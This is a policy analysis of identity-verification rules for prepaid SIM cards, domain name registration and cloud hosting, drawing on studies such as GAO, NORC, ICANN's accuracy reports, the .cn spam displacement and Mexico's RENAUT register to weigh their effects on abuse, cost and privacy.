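# Identity verification rules for phone numbers, domain names and hosting, and what they show about identifying cloud customers

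## What it means to require identity for a phone number, a domain or a server

An identity mandate is a legal or contractual duty on a provider to record who its customer is, before or while serving them. The idea comes from banking, where identifying customers and judging the risk they pose is called "know your customer", or KYC. For more than twenty years, governments and internet bodies have placed similar duties on companies that sell mobile phone lines and domain names, and less often on those that rent out servers. Fraudsters use all three, and recording customers' names is meant to deter them or help the police find them.

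### The services

A SIM card connects a phone to a mobile network and ties it to a number. A customer on a monthly contract usually goes through a credit check, and the operator keeps personal details to send bills. A prepaid customer pays in advance, so, as the campaign group Privacy International points out, the operator has no reason to keep personal details unless the law requires it. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, a policy paper from the mobile operators' trade association, reports that 72% of mobile subscriptions were prepaid at the end of 2020 and that some 160 governments required registration.

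A domain name is the readable address of a website, such as example.com. The registrant holds the name, the registrar sells it, and the registry runs the database for all names under one ending, such as .com or .dk. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's naming system, sets rules by contract for generic endings such as .com, while country endings such as .dk mostly have their own rules. Each registrant must give a name, a postal address, an email address and a phone number, according to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023). For decades anyone could read those details through a public lookup service, WHOIS, until data protection law closed most of it. Registrants could pay a privacy or proxy service to keep their contact details out of the public listing.

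A hosting provider rents out servers, or space on them. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is cloud computing in which the customer rents processing, storage or networks and runs its own software, while the provider manages the hardware. Hosting and IaaS overlap considerably. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule on identifying foreign cloud customers, defines IaaS to include free trials, parts of a shared machine and whole machines rented to one customer. The definition excludes domain registration because a registrar supplies no computing resource.

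Customers often buy these services from a reseller, a firm that buys them from the provider, so the provider may never have direct contact with the end user. ICANN's *Domain Name Industry* explains that registrars remain responsible for the domain names their resellers sell, although ICANN accredits only the registrars.

### Five steps, and where they break

Any identity mandate has to settle five things:

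1. Collect: which details the provider asks for.
2. Validate: how it checks that a detail is well formed or reachable, for example that an email address receives mail.
3. Verify: how it checks, against documents or a trusted record, that the customer is the person or company named.
4. Retain: how long it keeps the record, and how it keeps it current and safe.
5. Disclose: who may see the record, and on what grounds.

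A rule can succeed at one step and fail at the next, most often between validation and verification. This failure is easy to miss because the two words are often confused. ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee noted in SSAC (2013) that writers on domain names used them interchangeably, and it proposed three grades of check in their place. A syntactic check establishes that an entry looks like an email address, an operational check that mail sent there arrives, and an identity check that the entry matches a real person or company. Only the identity check is verification in the sense above, and it is also the expensive one. The committee expected software to do most of the syntactic and operational checking, but thought identity checks would generally need some human work and would be especially difficult when the provider never meets the customer.

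ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023), the contract that binds registrars, uses "verify" in a much weaker sense than confirming identity. Within 15 days of a registration, the registrar must send a code to the registrant's email address or phone and get a response. If none comes, it must check the contact details manually or suspend the domain. It need not ask for an identity document. Piscitello, in *Domain Name Email Verification is Contact Validation, not Authentication*, likens this to knocking on a door and learning that the room is occupied, but not who is inside. One investigator he quotes owns about 20 domains, forwards all their mail to a single inbox, and has passed such checks with thousands of different addresses. Software can also answer the verification emails.

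GSMA sorts SIM registration laws into three types, and Privacy International reports how common each was as of January 2020. In 81% of the countries with such laws, operators recorded the buyer's details and gave them to the authorities on request ("capture and store"). In 6%, operators sent the details to the authorities without being asked ("capture and share"). In 12%, operators checked the details against a central government database, a form of verification that GSMA calls "capture and validate".

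Verification itself has two parts, which *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's technical standard for identity checks, treats separately. The first part, which the guidelines call "validation", establishes that the document is genuine and accurate by examining it and comparing its details with the issuer's records. The second establishes that the person presenting the document is its rightful owner by comparing the applicant's face with the photograph. A stolen passport should pass the document examination but fail the face comparison.

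All of this applies to individual people. When the customer is a company, the provider has to find out who owns or controls it. The U.S. Department of Commerce proposed that cloud providers identify each "beneficial owner" of a corporate customer, meaning any individual who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it.

A verified record can soon be out of date, because people often change phone numbers and email addresses, and an account can change hands the day after sign-up. Even an accurate record may be out of reach of the police who need it if a foreign reseller holds it. Disclosing records too widely can also lead people to give false details. One reason SSAC listed for false domain records was that registrants did not want WHOIS to show their details to spammers and strangers.

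Some laws cover every step from collecting identity data to disclosing it. The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 does this for domain names in a single article, and *NIS2 and Domain Names* (DNSRF, 2024) explains that article paragraph by paragraph. Registries and registrars must collect and maintain accurate data, have verification procedures, publish data that is not personal, and disclose the rest on lawful and justified request. But the directive does not define verification. Its preamble mentions electronic identification, then states that providers should in particular verify at least one means of contact. Having the customer return a code sent by email would seem to be enough.

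### One fraudster, three purchases

In a hypothetical case, Victor plans to send text messages that appear to come from a parcel company and demand a small customs fee. He needs a phone number, a domain that resembles the company's, and a small server for the payment page. Jonas, who is short of money, has a valid identity card. The rule in force determines what the three providers learn.

| Rule | Phone shop and operator | Registrar | Hosting provider |
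|---|---|---|---|
| None | The number and the traffic on the line | An email address and a means of payment | An email address, a means of payment and the internet addresses Victor connects from |
| Self-declared details | A name and address that Victor wrote on a form | A name and address, plus an inbox or phone that answers | Whatever name Victor chose this time, perhaps a different one |
| Document check | That Jonas's identity card is genuine | The same, from a photograph of the card | The same; for a company account, that the company exists |
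| Document check and face match | That Jonas stood at the counter | That Jonas sat in front of a camera on the day of purchase | That Jonas opened the account, though not who logs in afterwards |

Without an identity rule, Victor doesn't need Jonas's help. Providers still collect some customer details because they want to be paid. Commenters told the U.S. Department of Commerce that American cloud companies don't all collect the same details but normally require an email address and a payment method. Victor's own payment card could identify him, so he uses someone else's.

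Self-declaration takes Victor a few more minutes. He can invent a person, or he can copy the name and address of a real one, who then becomes a straw registrant, someone whose lent, sold or stolen identity is used to register a service for another person. Copying is safer because ICANN's contract asks registrars to check, where feasible, that the street exists in the city and the city matches the postcode, and a real address passes. Victor can also use the phone he has just bought to receive the registrar's code. Temoshok and colleagues go further and accept a mobile phone account as identity evidence of the lowest accepted strength, reasoning that operators follow formal procedures when they open one. If the phone shop's procedure was poor, the error passes to every provider that relies on the number.

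A document check stops Victor from using an invented identity, or at least forces him to pay for a good forgery, but it does not stop him from using a real person's identity. A provider that examines only the card will accept a stolen or bought photograph of Jonas's card. Sometimes the shop itself misuses customers' identities. In its public guidance, the Singapore Police Force gives the example of a shop owner who registers an extra SIM in each customer's name, without the customer's knowledge, and sells it.

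Once the provider matches faces, a photograph of the card is no longer enough. Victor might feed a deepfake video into the check, or pose as an employer and trick Jonas into completing it for him. Temoshok and colleagues list both among the known attacks. Victor might also pay someone to supply a line. According to The Online Citizen's *Singapore tightens postpaid SIM card limit to 10 per person* (2026), Singapore's police arrested 35 people in nine days that January on suspicion of supplying lines in their own names, for S$15 to S$20 (from about US$11) a card. A willing seller has a true name, a genuine document and the right face, so every check works as designed but the provider still does not know who will use the line.

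Stronger checks do make registration harder for Victor. Instead of just typing a name, he has to obtain a document or, if the checks are stricter still, recruit a person who might later talk. How much that last risk matters depends on the law around the register. Singapore Law Watch's *Tougher laws for those who misuse SIM cards for scams, other crimes* describes a man who signed up for 11 lines in 2023 and sold them to a friend. Six of them were used in scams. The register held the correct name, but the man said he had known nothing about the scams, and the police could not take action against him. Singapore then created new offences aimed at people who hand over lines registered in their own names.

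### Deterring, tracing and excluding

Officials tend to defend identity mandates with three aims at once. The American cloud proposal states all three: to deter abuse of US servers, to help investigators who have legal process, and to let the government bar named foreign persons or customers from named countries. Evidence that a rule achieves one of these aims is weak evidence that it achieves another.

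A rule deters abuse if people commit less of it because of the rule. Showing this requires evidence that abuse fell after the rule took effect, compared with similar places without the rule, and that it did not rise by a matching amount elsewhere. The second condition is harder to show. Displacement is the movement of abuse to a provider, country or service with weaker checks, without a fall in the total. If a fraudster moves from a strict domain ending to a lax one, the strict registry's figures improve, but he defrauds as many people as before. The number of registered SIM cards is not evidence of deterrence.

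Tracing starts after the harm, so the useful evidence is in case files that show how often investigators asked for a record, how often it led them to the actual user, how often it led them to someone like Jonas, and whether payment or traffic data would have identified the user anyway. A rule's effect on tracing can differ sharply from its effect on deterrence. In comments on the accuracy of domain records, SSAC (2025) said that false details impair and slow down investigators but do not stop an abusive registrant from continuing to use the domain. A check that a registrar completes within 15 days may still help an investigator months later, but it does nothing against a scam that runs for a weekend.

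Exclusion means preventing particular countries or companies from buying the service. The provider has to finish the check before it delivers anything of value, and it has to establish the buyer's nationality and ownership, which takes more than a name and a working email address. Success depends on whether barred buyers can still get the service through a front company, a subsidiary or a reseller. Exclusion is probably the most demanding of the three aims, because a single barred buyer that gets through could rent as much as it wants and share it. Stopping nine barred buyers in ten may therefore achieve very little, while identifying nine culprits in ten would be a good result for a tracing rule.

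### Why the question arises for cloud computing

Customers can rent and replace a server quickly. In its 2024 proposal, the U.S. Department of Commerce argued that foreign hackers used American cloud services for theft and espionage, moved to new servers before anyone could follow them, and bought through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were. A newer concern was that such customers could rent enough computing power to train large AI models that would assist or automate their attacks. The department proposed that every US provider run a customer identification program (CIP), a written procedure for collecting, checking and keeping customers' identity details. Phone companies and domain registrars had already been subject to versions of that duty for years, so their experience is the obvious place to look for its likely effects.

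Identity rules for phones, domains and servers can be compared by their effect on abuse, their cost and exclusion, and their effect on privacy. The effect on abuse is the change in total abuse, after allowing for abuse that moves elsewhere. Cost and exclusion covers what providers and customers spend on the checks, and the honest customers who lose access because they cannot pass them, such as refugees without the required papers, an example GSMA gives. This exclusion is unintended, unlike the deliberate barring of a named company. Privacy covers who can read the collected data, how long it is kept, whether it leaks, and whether the state uses it for other purposes. Privacy International warns that a government could match phone numbers with voting preferences or health records to identify its political opponents or people living with HIV.

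## Domain registration before 2018: accuracy rules without proof of identity

WHOIS began as a directory that technicians used to find out whom to call when another network stopped working. *Internet Management* (2005), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, adds that police officers and owners of intellectual property later used it too. These newer users were often looking for people who did not want to be found. Fraudsters had good reason not to list a working phone number, but they filled in the same form as network operators, who wanted to be reachable.

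### A duty policed by complaint

ICANN's contracts required registrars that sold generic domain names to collect each registrant's name and postal address and publish them in a free public directory. Registrants had to keep these details accurate but did not have to prove them when they bought a name. Until 2013, ICANN relied mainly on reminders and complaints to correct errors afterwards.

ICANN's Whois Data Reminder Policy required registrars to show registrants their current record once a year and warn them that they could lose the domain if they gave false details. The reminder might well prompt someone who had moved house to correct their address, but someone who had invented an address could ignore it.

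Complaints were the remaining check on invented addresses. Anyone could report a false record, and the registrar then had to take reasonable steps to investigate and correct it. GAO tested this procedure in 2005. Its staff drew 300 domains at random from each of .com, .net and .org, found 45 with obviously invented details, and reported all 45 to ICANN. Thirty days later, 33 were still uncorrected. Eleven registrants had supplied new details that no longer looked false, though GAO did not check whether they were true. The last domain had been awaiting deletion before GAO reported it. The sample is small, but complaints that fail about three times in four are a weak deterrent, and a registrar that suspends a paying customer loses the renewal fee. ICANN told GAO that it planned to hire more people to follow up reports. Reminders and complaints have nevertheless remained in use. Registry Services'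 *usTLD WHOIS Accuracy Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists both a reminder policy and a public reporting tool for .us, the country-code domain of the United States.

Registrants who didn't want to lie or publish a home address could pay for a privacy or proxy service. A privacy service leaves the customer's name in WHOIS but substitutes other contact details. A proxy service registers the domain in its own name and lets the customer use it. Under ICANN's contract, the proxy is liable for harm the customer does with the domain unless it reveals the customer's identity to someone who presents reasonable evidence of that harm. In 2009, an estimated 14.7% of domains used such services, according to the *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010), which ICANN commissioned from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago.

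NORC compared WHOIS to a telephone directory that allows no unlisted numbers. People who disliked the exposure had a motive to obscure their details, and proxy services removed that motive by hiding the details for a fee. NORC presumed that customers gave these services accurate data, or at least a valid credit card. But the contract did not require the services to check identity documents, so an investigator who got past the proxy might still find an invented name.

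### How much of the register was true

GAO counted details as false only if they looked obviously and intentionally false, without checking them against any other source. By that test, 5.1% of domains had false details. Adding the records with required fields left blank brought the total to 8.7%, or 3.9 million domains. These figures are minimums, because an invented name at a real address would have passed.

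NORC did the checks that GAO had left out. It sampled 1,419 domains from the five largest generic top-level domains, clustered in 16 countries to keep costs down, and tested each record in three ways. Researchers first compared the postal address with postal records and maps to see whether mail would arrive. They then searched phone books and other sources outside WHOIS for a link between the name and the address. Finally, they telephoned the registrant on a number they had found independently and asked whether that person had registered the domain and whether every detail was correct.

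Only 23% of records fully passed all three tests, but the other 77% were not all false. In another 23% of cases, the registrant confirmed owning the domain, but no independent source tied the name to the address, which can happen to anyone with an unlisted phone number. In a further 25%, the address was good and NORC could trace the registrant but never got an interview. When NORC relaxed its tests to count tracing the registrant as a link and ignore small errors, the share of accurate records doubled to 46%. NORC expected to find most of the deliberate concealment among the 29% of records with serious faults, which included the 8% that failed every test.

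Many of the errors came from simple confusion. One registrant wrote "self" in the name field, apparently because the domain itself contained the name. Another gave the address of the person whose computer she had used. More than a fifth of the registrants NORC interviewed had never heard of WHOIS.

Records in the name of a privacy or proxy service, or of a holder of many domains, passed all three tests 41% of the time, compared with 14% for records in the name of an individual. A proxy company has no reason to hide its own address, so a record could be accurate without identifying who ran the website.

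NORC also looked for stolen identities. None of the 529 registrants it spoke to denied having registered the domain, so identity theft was probably rare, below 1%, among registrants whom a researcher could reach by phone. NORC's explanation was that nobody needed to steal an identity when any name would be accepted. If that is right, there were no straw registrants in 2009 because the rule required so little, and a stricter rule would have created demand for them.

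In *Comments on the NORC Study*, Bruen (2010), writing for the anti-abuse group KnujOn, took the results as confirmation that deliberate falsehood was widespread and that criminals routinely used it to hide. NORC's data can't settle this, because the sample represented all domains, most of them harmless. It could show how common bad records were overall, but not how common they were among criminals. Even basic facts about registrants were hard to establish. NORC's later *WHOIS Registrant Identification Study* examined 1,600 domains and found that 39% appeared to belong to companies or other legal persons, but it could not classify some registrants even after extensive searching.

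NORC suggested that registrars could improve accuracy by at least matching the registrant's name and address to the credit card used to pay, since banks usually ask for proof of both. It acknowledged that this check was weak because stolen card details were easy to buy and a thief needs the card for only a few minutes. It also warned that greater accuracy would cost more, that registrants would end up paying for it, and that a registrar acting alone would be at a commercial disadvantage.

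### China asks for papers

The accuracy studies measured how many records were true, but not whether true records reduce abuse. The first good evidence on that question came from China.

For much of 2007 and 2008, CNNIC, the registry for .cn, offered domains for one yuan (about 10 to 15 US cents) and required very little paperwork. Spammers bought them in bulk, because a blocklist entry for one domain does not block the next. Spamhaus (2009), an anti-spam organisation, reported that by late 2009 many networks outside China had started blocking mail that contained .cn links. This must have hurt honest Chinese businesses too. CNNIC announced new rules on 11 December 2009 and enforced them from 14 December. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that applicants now had to submit a written form with a business licence and an identity card. Private individuals could no longer register.

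This was a document check, far stricter than anything ICANN asked for. It applied only to .cn and began on a known day, so researchers could compare .cn with other endings before and after. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) made this comparison using three spam feeds covering mid-November 2009 to mid-March 2010. The feeds came from mail traps, which are domains and mailboxes set up only to attract spam. The researchers counted the domains advertised in the messages by ending, then repeated the count with a widely used blocklist. They also looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000 of the domains, so they could tell when a spammer bought a domain from when he used it.

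Spammers almost stopped buying .cn domains within days. Before December they had rarely bought .ru, the Russian ending. They registered a burst of .ru domains straight after leaving .cn, and from mid-January their .ru purchases climbed to the level .cn had once had. Purchases in .com, .net and .org stayed steady throughout. The spam itself changed later. Spammers kept sending .cn links for about six weeks, apparently until they had used up their stock, and then replaced them with .ru links within one week in late January. The total volume of spam did not change. Liu and colleagues called the result displacement, and their data fit that description very closely.

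Virus Bulletin (2010), a security publication, also described .ru domains replacing .cn domains in spam that February. Softpedia's *Drop in CN Spam after NIC Changes Registration Policy* reports that links to free web hosting services, a second way around the rule, became 25% more common in spam between 14 and 17 December. A spammer who puts a page on a free blogging site doesn't need his own domain, so he could have avoided even a rule that covered every domain ending.

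The case is weaker as evidence about identity checks in particular, because the lowest reported price of a .cn domain rose to 69 yuan, about $10, when the paperwork requirement began. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the effect to price and describe the spammers as moving to the next cheapest ending. These data cannot show how many would have stayed if CNNIC had asked for papers and kept the price at one yuan. A large part of the fall in purchases also came before the announcement, which made the researchers suspect that some buyers had inside knowledge. They measured email spam over four months, so they could not say what happened to phishing or to the number of people defrauded.

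The claim that the rule reduced spam still fails. Whether the paperwork or the price drove spammers out of .cn, they could register domains elsewhere at little cost.

KrebsOnSecurity reported in early 2010 that the Russian registry would demand similar documents from 1 April and expected the spammers to move on again. Yet in August, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*, the security firm M86 found that a third of the different domains it saw in spam ended in .ru. Perhaps Russian registrars enforced the rule loosely, or forged papers got through, or spammers had stocked up on domains again. M86's count does not show which explanation is right, but it suggests that a document rule that seemed to work in one country may not work in another.

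The Chinese rule also barred anyone who was not a business from registering a domain. In Fox Business' *Spam-linked Chinese domain registrar caught in porn cleanup*, Zhao Wei, who ran the Beijing security company KnownSec, called the ban on individuals a temporary solution because keeping it would limit the growth of the internet.

Liu and colleagues compared the .cn case with an intervention that involved no identity check. In September 2010 eNom, a large American registrar, agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that vets online pharmacies, to find customers selling drugs illegally. eNom then began putting domains on hold, which makes them stop working. The researchers had independently identified 1,223 .com domains at eNom that were advertised in spam and led to online pharmacies. eNom put 825 of them, or 67%, on hold by late January 2011. Owners moved another 151 to other registrars,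 100 of them to a single company within three days.

This took away domains that spammers had already paid for and advertised, whereas CNNIC had left existing .cn domains working. But eNom held only 9% of the 14,286 pharmacy domains that the researchers had identified, and again overall activity did not fall appreciably. Liu and colleagues concluded that a higher minimum price worldwide would probably slow spammers down, though every other buyer would pay more too, and that a higher price in one country would do little.

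### What the 2013 contract required

ICANN adopted milder rules than CNNIC. Police agencies, backed by the governments that advise ICANN, had pressed it for stricter checks, and in 2012 and 2013 it negotiated a new contract with the registrars. Under the final text, a registrar has 15 days to check the contact details after someone registers a domain, transfers it to a new registrar or changes its holder. The registrar first checks that every required field is filled in and that email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses follow the standard formats. Where technically and commercially feasible, it also checks that the parts of the postal address agree with each other. It then sends a code to the registrant's email address or phone, and if nobody returns the code, it checks the details manually or suspends the domain. The 15 days start again if the contact details change or if there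 is a sign that they are wrong, such as a yearly reminder that bounces. A registrant who deliberately gives false details, or ignores the registrar's questions about them for more than 15 days, faces suspension or loss of the domain.

The checks have important exceptions. A registrar does not have to recheck contact details that have already passed unless it has reason to doubt them, so someone who buys 500 domains with one working email address has to answer only one email. If the customer account holder is not the registrant and does not reply, the registrar must check manually but does not have to suspend any domains.

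The contract also took effect gradually. It bound each registrar only once the registrar had signed it, and older domains stayed exempt until something about them changed. zonedit's *The ICANN Whois Accuracy Program (WAP)* (2015), a registrar's notice to its customers, gives 23 June 2015 as the date of its own change and refers to a blog post entitled "Unfortunately, we have renewed our ICANN accreditation".

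Early drafts contained two stricter clauses that negotiators later dropped. An earlier version of ICANN's *WHOIS Accuracy Program Specification* (2013) required registrars to finish their checks before a domain resolved, meaning before it worked when typed into a browser. By March 2013, ICANN's proposal and the registrars' rival text both allowed 15 days. The June 2012 draft also required registrars to re-check each registrant's email address at least once a year. A marked-up version from ICANN (2013), dated 22 April, replaces the yearly check with one triggered by a bounced message or similar warning.

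The loss of the check before activation was serious for deterrence. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study of one large spam operation in which the average advertised domain lasted less than six days, well short of the 15-day deadline. Still, a check before activation would have delayed a spammer only by the minute it takes to open an email. The yearly re-check would mainly have helped investigators, by keeping the contacts in old records reachable.

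The police gained a faster way to reach registrars. The contract requires each registrar to run an abuse line around the clock for the authorities in its own country, and someone with the power to act must review a well-founded report within 24 hours. Given what happened at eNom, this may have helped more against an active scam than a more accurate address would have.

### What changed after 2013

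ICANN measured the results through its Accuracy Reporting System, which tested a new sample of records about every six months from 2015. ICANN's *WHOIS Accuracy Reporting System (ARS) Phase 2 Cycle 6 Report* (2018) covers 12,000 records from January 2018, although damaged data reduced the phone and postal tests to 11,162. Testers ran the syntactic and operational checks that SSAC had distinguished, but no identity checks. The operational checks tested whether the email went through, the phone rang and the post arrived, according to ICANN's *WHOIS ARS Project Information* (2023).

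Older domains were exempt from the new rule, so the 2018 sample allows a rough comparison of covered and exempt records. All the email addresses worked in 93.9% of covered records and 89.5% of exempt ones. For phone numbers the shares were 60.2% and 59.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Age may explain part of the email gap, since exempt records were older and people abandon inboxes. The pattern makes sense if registrars mostly chose to send an email, the cheaper of the two permitted checks, and checked only that phone numbers had the right number of digits.

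Between June 2015 and January 2018, the share of domains under the new rule rose from 33% to 70%, and the share of records with everything in the right format rose from 73% to 82%. But the share in which everything worked fell from 65% to 56%, because working phone numbers dropped from 74% to 60%. The last part of the drop in working phone numbers was steep enough that ICANN re-checked its testing and wondered whether the approach of European data protection law had led people to alter or remove their numbers. Missing numbers became rarer, though, and nearly all the failures were invalid or disconnected lines.

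The number of honest people who lost a working domain under the rule is unknown. A suspension for not responding looks the same whether the registrant is a fraudster or someone who changed jobs and lost the old mailbox. In ICANN's sample, the registrant's email address failed in 6.6% of records, which is equivalent to about 12 million domains. Many of those must have been abandoned, and others were exempt, so the number of real losses would be far smaller. When ICANN reviewed the rule in 2015, its Business Constituency, which represents commercial users, agreed that registrars should suspend a domain only after a manual check had failed. But the contract lets the registrar choose either suspension or a manual check, and suspending a domain that earns a few dollars a year is cheaper than paying someone to make phone calls. The 2023 version of ICANN's contract still contains an accuracy programme,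 under a new name.

By 2018 anyone who wanted to argue about WHOIS could pick a number to suit.

| Study | Records | What counted as accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2005 | 900 | All required fields filled in, nothing obviously false | 91% |
| NORC, 2010, strict | 1,419 | Mail arrives, independent link between name and address, registrant confirms every detail | 23% |
| NORC, 2010, relaxed | 1,419 | Mail arrives, researchers can trace the registrant, who confirms owning the domain | 46% |
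| ICANN, 2018, any contact | 12,000 | At least one email address or phone number works | 98% |
| ICANN, 2018, all contacts | 12,000 | Every email address, phone number and postal address works | 56% |

Greimann (2018), of the registrar Key-Systems, took the 98% in *New WHOIS ARS Report (Phase 2 Cycle 6) Now Available* as clear evidence that reaching registrants was no longer as big a problem as people claimed. That is a fair reading for a technician trying to fix a broken connection, but a detective needs something closer to NORC's strict test, and even NORC didn't ask to see identity cards. The gap between 23% and 98% is weak evidence about whether records improved between 2009 and 2018, because the two studies measured different things. In May 2018, four months after ICANN drew its sample, European data protection law took effect and registrars hid most registrants' details from the public,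 so outside researchers could no longer repeat NORC's test.

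## Prepaid SIM registration from 2003 to 2013

A growing number of governments required phone shops to see an identity document before selling a prepaid SIM. This was a stricter check than domain registrars had to make, since they only had to confirm that a customer answered an email or a phone. GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013) traces these laws to 2003, when Brazil, Germany and Switzerland introduced registration. By July 2013, GSMA counted at least 80 countries that had a mandate or were actively considering one, 37 of them in Africa.

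### The case for a name on every line

Prepaid phones suited both criminals and people with no credit history because buyers could pay cash without answering questions. According to GSMA, Doris Leuthard told the Swiss parliament during a debate in March 2003 that prepaid phones were involved in 60 to 70% of intercept operations, and in 90 to 100% of those in organised crime cases. Prepaid phones were widely used (77% of SIMs worldwide by 2013), so 60 to 70% may not have been unusual, but a share near 100% does suggest that gangs preferred them.

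Other governments wanted registration to help fight particular crimes. *Mandatory Registration of SIM Cards* (Mirugi-Mukundi, 2010) lists the reasons African governments gave. Kidnappers of oil workers in Nigeria and hijackers of ships off Somalia made their ransom demands by mobile phone. In Kenya, convicts phoned people from prison to demand money. Anonymous text messages had incited violence after Kenya's 2007 election, and the security ministry said the police could not trace or arrest the senders because the phones were not linked to an identity. Mexico's legislators wanted to stop extortion and kidnapping, and Britain considered requiring registration after the London bombings of July 2005.

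Police argue for SIM registration mainly because it helps them start an investigation. Detectives often have only a phone number, taken from a victim's handset or a suspect's call records. If the number is prepaid and anonymous, they have to work out who uses it from the phone's locations and calls, which may take too long in a kidnapping. A register gives them someone to interview. Even if that person lent or sold the SIM, they may know who took it. Police can also search a register by name to find a suspect's other lines to intercept.

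### At the shop counter

Under the usual "capture and store" laws, the customer showed one of several accepted documents, and the seller looked at it and wrote down the details. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) lists Pakistan, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates among the countries where operators could check a customer against a national identity register. Where no such register was available, the check usually depended on the seller inspecting the document by eye. Fingerprint checks spread mainly after 2013.

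Sellers were badly placed to check customers' identity documents. Many ran kiosks or corner shops and earned a commission on each SIM, so turning away a customer with a doubtful ID cost them money. Australian law enforcement agencies warned in 2013 that people could get round the checks fairly easily because shops had trouble telling whether a document was valid. Some Australian criminals reportedly bought phone shops to secure their own supply of untraceable SIMs. China responded by stopping newsstands and convenience stores from selling SIMs, which made sellers easier to supervise but also made SIMs harder to buy.

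Honest customers also produced misleading records. GSMA notes that in many markets the head of a household buys and activates the SIMs for the whole family. A detective who looks up a teenager's number may therefore get the father's name, which is a useful lead but poor evidence of who made a call.

Customers who already had a SIM had to come back and register it, so governments set deadlines and threatened to disconnect anyone who missed them. South Africa required registration of every new SIM from July 2009 and gave existing customers until December 2010. Many regulators postponed their deadlines repeatedly. Rwanda postponed its deadline several times but still disconnected more than 485,000 SIMs in 2013.

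### Spread through Africa, and the cost to users

A 2006 survey of 24 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that nine required prepaid SIM registration. From that year, the requirement spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa with little or no public debate, according to *The rise of African SIM registration* (Donovan and Martin, 2014). The potential harm was large in Africa because about 95% of the continent's SIMs were prepaid in 2013 and many people had no identity papers.

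In *Implications of mandatory registration of mobile phone users in Africa*, Jentzsch (2012) studied the effect of registration mandates on phone use in 32 sub-Saharan countries from 2000 to 2010. Jentzsch used a fixed-effects model, which essentially compares each country with itself before and after its mandate, to remove the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as geography. Jentzsch found that mandatory registration slowed growth in mobile penetration, the number of subscriptions relative to the population.

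The slowdown came while mobile subscriptions were growing quickly. Jentzsch (2012), in *Registration of Mobile Phone Users in Africa Depresses Growth in Mobile Telephony*, reports that subscriptions in 47 countries of the region grew by an average of 44% a year between 2005 and 2010. Jentzsch says registration could hold growth back because it adds to the customer's costs and because some people cannot produce the documents.

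The result is plausible but limited. Comparing a country with itself does not rule out the effects of other changes that happened at about the same time as the law. Jentzsch acknowledges that markets may have been filling up, and growth would have slowed anyway in a country that passed its law as this happened. Subscriptions are also a rough measure of how many people have phone access. Many customers carried SIMs from two or three networks for better coverage or cheaper calls, and if registration made them give up one of these, the count fell without anyone losing access. However, the data end in 2010, before some of the largest disconnections, so they could exclude the worst of the harm.

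Three years later, in November 2013, Niger's regulator cut off 1.7 million of the country's 5.4 million mobile lines to curb anonymous calls by criminals (*Niger cuts off third of mobile phones to stop crime*, 2013). Annan and Sanoh (2017), in *Mobile infrastructure and rural business enterprises*, used the cut-off as a natural experiment. They estimated that households that stopped using mobile phones because of it became about 33 percentage points less likely to run a business outside farming. They also found signs that women lost more than men. The estimate covers only households that stopped using phones, and many others presumably just registered, but it is still a large loss for people whom nobody suspected of a crime.

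### Mexico's RENAUT

Mexico tried registration and gave it up within three years. Its register, RENAUT (the National Register of Mobile Telephone Users), began as a bill in June 2007. The Senate approved the reform in September 2008 (Cienfuegos Salgado, *El Registro Nacional de Usuarios de Telefonía Móvil*), and the government published the decree on 9 February 2009. Operators had to cancel the lines of customers who did not register by 10 April 2010. They challenged that duty in the Supreme Court and lost (Illand Murga, *La cancelación de líneas de telefonía móvil que no hayan sido registradas*, 2017).

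Customers could register by text message instead of going to a shop. Dante Haro Reyes, a law professor quoted in Universidad de Guadalajara's *Difícil frenar la delincuencia con el registro de celulares*, pointed out that they could send false details. To prevent this, the interior ministry, which ran Mexico's population register and held the RENAUT data, was supposed to check each customer's CURP, the code that identifies a person in that register. After the deadline, the head of the telecoms regulator, de Swaan, was still asking the ministry to check the codes, according to Portal Político. He also wanted the operators to build and run the database themselves, as the reform had originally proposed.

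RENAUT therefore collected names on a huge scale before anyone had verified them. An extortionist could register under an invented name or a neighbour's. A Senate committee accepted that the arguments for RENAUT seemed valid, since criminals used phones that anyone could buy without controls, but it complained that nobody had explained how the ministry would guarantee that the data were true. Portal Político reported that the committee asked the ministry to explain how reliable the data were.

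The data also leaked. According to *Ficha técnica sobre la minuta sobre el Padrón Nacional de Usuarios* (2021), a briefing by the Mexican digital rights group R3D, someone soon put the database up for sale for 500 pesos, roughly US$40 at the time. The register was meant to help catch extortionists, but it may also have helped them, since they can use a list that matches names to phone numbers.

Mexico repealed the law in 2012 after an official assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes in question. GSMA summarises the Senate's reasons. Legislators had wrongly assumed that criminals would use SIMs registered to themselves or their accomplices. Operators sold SIMs through thousands of agents who could not always check what customers told them. People had no incentive to update their records when their details changed. The rule also gave criminals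 a reason to steal phones, register fraudulently or bring in SIMs from abroad, and it could lead the police to accuse someone whose identity had been stolen.

The weakest of the Senate's reasons was that recorded extortion calls and kidnappings had risen between 2009 and 2010. Campaigners have often repeated this, and R3D described the rise in recorded calls as a rise in extortion itself. Customers had until April 2010 to register, so the comparison is between a year of registration and a year when registration was still under way for the first few months. Victims may also have reported more calls because the government was talking about extortion. The Senate's figures don't include a comparison with similar places that had no register, like the one Liu and colleagues made for .cn.

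The other reasons are better because they explain how the register failed. They apply most to a register that accepts whatever people type, and less to one that checks each customer against a reliable record. Mexico has since returned to the idea with stricter rules.

### "No empirical evidence"

GSMA drew a broader conclusion than the Mexican Senate. In 2013 it wrote that there was no empirical evidence that registration reduces crime, or that countries without registration face a greater risk of crime or terrorism. It repeated the first claim in 2016. Opponents of registration have quoted GSMA ever since.

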